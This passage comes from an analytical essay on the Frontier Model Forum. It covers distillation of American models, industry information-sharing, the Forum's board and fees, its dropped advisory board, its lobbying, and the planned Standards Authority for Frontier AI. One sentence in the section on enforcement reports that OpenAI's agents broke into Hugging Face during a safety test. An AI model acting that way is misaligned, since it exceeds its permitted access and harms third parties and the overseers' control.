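That reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect is uncertain. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Meserole said that foreign models used to trail American ones by perhaps 12 to 18 months and now trailed by about four to six. He said a large ecosystem for distilling American models had grown up over the same period, and he did not think the two were unrelated. They may well be related, but the timing alone can't show how much of the progress came from copying and how much from the foreign developers' own research.

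The obvious objection is that the companies are also protecting their business. FDD's brief supports the cooperation but also calls distillation a "significant business risk", because many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones. The role of the terms of service strengthens the objection, since a company's terms protect its commercial interests as well as the public. A rival could break them by copying a model to write better advertisements, not only by copying it to write malware. The Forum's brief includes general reasoning and image interpretation among the usual targets of distillation, alongside coding and science.

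The timing also suggests some self-interest. The Forum published its brief on 23 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic published its own report on distillation attacks and eleven days after OpenAI and Google had both raised the subject. This doesn't make the safety argument false, since a company can have two good reasons for doing the same thing. But each member gains by helping the others against distillation, so their work on it is weak evidence that they will share information that could hurt them, such as a report of a dangerous capability in their own model, where the reporting company takes most of the risk.

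Even this cooperation is limited. Meserole told the subcommittee that antitrust concerns had made the Forum fairly conservative about discussing how to identify distillation, and added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it." The caution is understandable, because competitors who agreed to refuse a customer could be accused of an illegal boycott.

Others doubt that the companies can solve the problem alone. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, and favours government action, including export controls on the computing power that large-scale distillation needs. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told the subcommittee that companies used Chinese models because they were the best available with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. He said the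 United States should support competitive open models of its own. That could reduce dependence on Chinese technology, but it would do less about misuse, since people can often strip the safeguards from an open model wherever it was made.

The hearing covered both safety and competition. The House Homeland Security Committee's notice about it, *ICYMI* (2026), opened with the need for American leadership in developing and deploying frontier models.

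### Meserole's case for trusted channels

Meserole listed several existing channels that he wanted policymakers to build on. Many developers had voluntary arrangements with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The Forum connected the companies to each other, and older industries had their own bodies for exchanging warnings about cyberattacks.

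He asked for legal clarity on what security information companies could exchange under antitrust and export-control law, particularly about distillation. He also wanted clarity on when the government might have to make public the sensitive information that companies gave it voluntarily. He added that information-sharing channels should carry a small number of meaningful warnings, so that important ones did not get lost.

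There is a good practical case for this. In July 2025 the government planned a new centre for sharing information about AI threats, but FDD noted that it had no timetable by the following February. Others besides Meserole were asking for it. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, had told lawmakers that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" to the government and to one another.

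But Meserole also said that policymakers had known too little about the progress of AI hacking skills, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in the existing channels. The Forum's private channel had been running for more than a year by then, but it did not reach governments. The Forum also published papers that anyone could read, but these had evidently not been enough to keep policymakers informed.

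The Forum makes a related legal argument in its May 2026 brief. It distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities after something has gone wrong, often because the law requires it. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing should not automatically trigger incident reporting, or companies will share less. Near misses and early warning signs would mostly go through voluntary channels. The concern about incentives is fair, and other industries have faced it, but the arrangement would also let companies decide whether to tell anyone outside about a near miss.

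Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, asked the witnesses what would have happened if Anthropic had not warned the government and important technology companies about Mythos before making it widely available. He praised the company for the warning, which gave them time to find and fix flaws in their own systems. President Trump had signed an executive order that week on early government access to frontier models, but that access was also voluntary, and Magaziner said the country was still "crossing our fingers". Cable preferred the voluntary approach and wanted defenders to have wide access to the best models. When Magaziner returned to the subject, Meserole spoke about the government's need for technical expertise and did not say whether vetting should be compulsory.

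## Who controls the Forum, and the doubts about its independence

Meserole may have avoided the question of compulsory vetting because the Forum has a policy against lobbying. In his written testimony, he had promised to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and cited the policy in a footnote.

The four founders promised that the Forum would not lobby, although the law allows it to. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations, which can lobby without limit to promote their industry's common interests. A charity under section 501(c)(3), by contrast, can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work. The founders' choice of a legal form that permits lobbying proves little by itself, because a group of competitors funded by membership fees fits the category naturally.

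### Fees and the operating board

The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Membership grew from four companies to six in 2024, so the figures would fit a flat fee of about $500,000 per company, but this is only a guess because the Forum does not publish its fees. The grants it made from the Fund in November 2025 exceeded either year's revenue, so the Fund's money must be separate.

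For companies of this size, $500,000 is a negligible sum, about what the Fund paid for one research project in its second round. The Forum could not survive without the six companies, but none of them would suffer financially if it closed.

Each member has one representative on the operating board.

| Company | Representative | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
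| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six board members have titles in policy or public affairs, and no title clearly belongs to a researcher or engineer. Technical staff do take part in the Forum's work, for example in its biology group, which includes specialists from inside and outside the companies. But most of the people who oversee Meserole have jobs presenting their employers' views to governments and the public. Neither the annual report nor the governance page explains how the board votes or whether one company can block a decision.

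### Getting in

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, which fulfilled Meserole's plan to admit new members that year. No other company had joined by June 2026, and all six members are American.

The Frontier Model Forum sets some substantive conditions for joining. According to its *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for dealing with them. It must also support outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society, and show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company that has never delayed a model could still qualify if its procedures allow for a delay.

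Members also promise to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. This gives the staff some protection, because a company that dislikes a report should not be able to stop paying the next month. But if the promise applied to the founders from the start, their first three years ended in July 2026.

These are all conditions for admission. The page does not mention any later check that members still meet them, or any way to suspend or expel members that do not.

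### The advisory board

Outsiders were supposed to have a role in this structure through an advisory board. In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up the board "over the coming months", with members from varied backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. The companies repeated the promise when they appointed Meserole in October. In December he wrote that the Forum would announce the board in 2024 and that its members would help shape future work and research.

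In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still said on its website that a "global advisory board" of leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence from the otherwise similar description of its governance. The annual report lists no advisory board, and no title in the Forum's list of publications and news announces one.

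The Forum almost certainly never named the board, and it does not seem to have explained why. The board's planned role had already shrunk from guiding strategy in July 2023 to only informing the work by September 2024.

An advisory board would have given outside experts a formal position from which to ask awkward questions about the agenda, or to resign publicly if nobody listened. It would have had no vote, though, and companies could have ignored its advice. GIFCT, the counter-terrorism body that Meserole had worked with, planned for an independent advisory committee when it became a charity. The Forum consults outsiders when it chooses to, and it decides whom to consult and what to ask them.

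Over the same two years, the Forum also dropped the word "independent" from the aim stated on its website. In 2024 it aimed to advance "independent research and science" on AI safety, and it now aims to advance the science. It may only have been tidying the wording.

### Who sets the agenda and pays the staff

Critics doubted from the beginning that the companies could oversee themselves. One was Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics. In an interview with Marketplace (2023) a week after the Forum's launch, she agreed that the technology industry did not have the best record of overseeing itself. She said people from banking or health care were often shocked to learn what technology companies were allowed to do.

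Chowdhury wanted the industry to build on the model of Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. She acknowledged complaints that its scope was too narrow, but preferred it to "starting all over from scratch and saying the companies can self-regulate".

The critics are right that member companies control the Forum's agenda. Company representatives oversee the director, and no outsider has a formal say. The effect is clearest in the topics the Forum leaves out. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks, but not discrimination, jobs, or the effects of chatbots on children, even though companies must acknowledge societal risks to join.

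This narrow focus is defensible. An organisation with $3 million a year cannot study everything, and competitors are more likely to cooperate on preventing a biological attack than on problems caused by their most profitable products. But an organisation with other sponsors might have chosen differently, so readers should not treat the Forum's list of risks as a neutral ranking of what matters most.

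The source of the staff's pay matters less to the Forum's independence than it seems. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, yet the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. American stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that polices them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in July 2026 that a body to test frontier models would need "substantial" industry funding to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

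He is probably right about the cost, but it matters more whether the companies can withdraw their money after an unwelcome decision. A brokerage has to keep paying FINRA because it normally cannot leave and still deal with the public, whereas a member of the Forum can leave once its commitment ends and continue selling AI as before. Meserole's staff may be entirely honest and still know this when they decide what to publish.

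### Does the Forum lobby?

On the day the Forum launched, Confino asked Mark Fagan about undue influence. Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who had written a book on lobbying, said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking could count as lobbying. In his view, people who visit policymakers are there to argue for whoever they represent, which for a company means its shareholders.

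By that definition the Forum does lobby. The Frontier Model Forum lists five formal comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026:

- on draft guidance about the misuse of dual-use models (September 2024);
- on the safety of chemical and biological AI models (December 2024);
- on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (March 2025);
- on an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI (September 2025);
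- on the security of AI agents (March 2026).

Most of these concern technical guidance, where a group of developers has the most to contribute. The Action Plan, by contrast, set out the government's general policy on AI.

The main US law on lobbying disclosure defines lobbying more narrowly than Fagan does. It exempts testimony to a congressional committee and written answers to a public request for comments. The Forum can therefore do both without breaking its policy, at least if "lobbying" has its legal meaning. Public comments are also easier to defend than private meetings, since opponents can read them and reply.

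Still, the policy is less reassuring than it appears. Meserole asked Congress to build on existing information channels and clarify antitrust law. Both requests were policy recommendations, and both would benefit the Forum's members. The restriction also barely limits the companies, because they can make their own case in Washington. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June 2026, as Thomas (2026) recounts in Lawfare.

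Fagan thought policymakers, not the Forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence, since they have the power to make the rules. He expected them to be cautious about the Forum but also to make use of it, because the companies know how their systems were built and what data went into them. An outside regulator without that knowledge could easily write a rule that companies can satisfy without making anything safer.

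This is a fair division of responsibility, but it asks a lot of policymakers. Fagan himself said that regulators "will always be behind". Officials who cannot check a company's technical claims will struggle to tell when those claims are self-serving. Governments need their own experts and testing, and the Forum has supported some of that work. In February 2024 it became a founding member of the consortium around the government's new AI Safety Institute, and Meserole praised the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, for her leadership.

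The charge that voluntary work delays binding law is harder to test, because nobody can know what Congress would have passed without the Forum. The members do not share a single position on regulation, as their 2026 argument over a new standards body showed, so it would be too simple to call the Forum their joint effort to block regulation. But politicians who do not want to legislate can cite voluntary work as a reason to wait, whatever the people doing that work intended.

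### No power over a member

The Forum has no known power to inspect a member, punish it or stop a release. By contrast, FINRA and its predecessors wrote rules, inspected firms, investigated possible violations, and disciplined or expelled members, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, supervised these bodies and reviewed their rules.

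The Forum does not appear to have publicly faulted a member either. No title in its list of publications, testimony and news up to September 2026 criticises one. It had at least one occasion to do so in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. No title in the list mentions the incident.

The Forum may raise concerns privately even when it says nothing in public, and there is a serious case for discretion. The companies would probably send fewer warnings through its confidential channel if a warning could lead to a public reprimand. Because the Forum depends on companies volunteering confidential information, it is badly placed to act as a watchdog as well.

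That makes the Forum's limits easier to excuse, but it also means that someone else has to scrutinise its members. If the Forum never criticises a member in public, outsiders can't judge from its silence whether a release was safe.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

By 2026 three of the Forum's founders were working on a separate body with a larger role. Thomas, from outside the companies, had first made the legal argument for one in April, proposing a self-regulatory organisation for AI under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA. Google adopted the structure in its June framework and called it a "FARO". Hassabis published his own version on 14 July, calling for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, and told Axios he wanted it working before the end of the year.

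The Trump administration was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that it was still unclear which tests the government wanted, who would pay, or what role the SEC would have. Policy experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations about how such a watchdog could be designed. Elham Tabassi, a former government AI adviser, now directs the Brookings initiative that Meserole once led.

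The federal version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes the failure to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. After that, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

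On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead with a new body without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed nine days earlier that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea.

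As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group thought the Center lacked the resources to keep up.

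The companies were considering well-known outsiders for the top posts, including the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list. A chief executive that prominent could be harder to overrule than the director of a small trade body, but this would depend on who could dismiss them, which is not in the published accounts.

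Without government backing, the comparison with FINRA is much weaker. FINRA gets its authority from the SEC, and the law gives brokers little choice but to obey it. Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers were still unspecified. An Authority that companies could leave at will would have the Forum's main weakness, even with better standards and a famous chief executive. Certified auditors could still make some difference, because customers, insurers and investors might refuse to deal with a developer that had failed an audit.

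The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis wants independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he starts from the fact that AI companies already have internal safety systems. His argument is a good one against letting a president decide which models are safe, but it supports the companies' plan only if the new body is also independent of the companies.

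Others thought the plan would protect its sponsors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to the leading companies deciding who writes them. Gomez competes with these companies, but his worry is practical, because the Authority would set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation. A costly test that Google could afford might keep a smaller rival out of the market. Stan also names Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among recent critics of industry self-regulation.

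Meta's position is the most awkward for the Forum. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. Meta sits on the Forum's operating board with the three companies that were promoting it. According to 李, the working group did not expect to include Meta in the first round of evaluations, but Meta's models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

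Published accounts describe no formal link between the Authority and the Forum. Their work overlaps considerably, because the Forum has already published papers on third-party assessments, incident reporting and safety frameworks. 李 presents the Authority as a body with more power than the Forum to implement measures, and possibly a direct role in testing. The three companies have not said publicly why they did not give the Forum that role. Meta's opposition would have made this difficult, and a body that competitors use for confidential warnings may not be the right one to certify their auditors.

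One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. According to 李, this person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up new bodies. The Authority was still a plan when Stan wrote about it on 28 September 2026.
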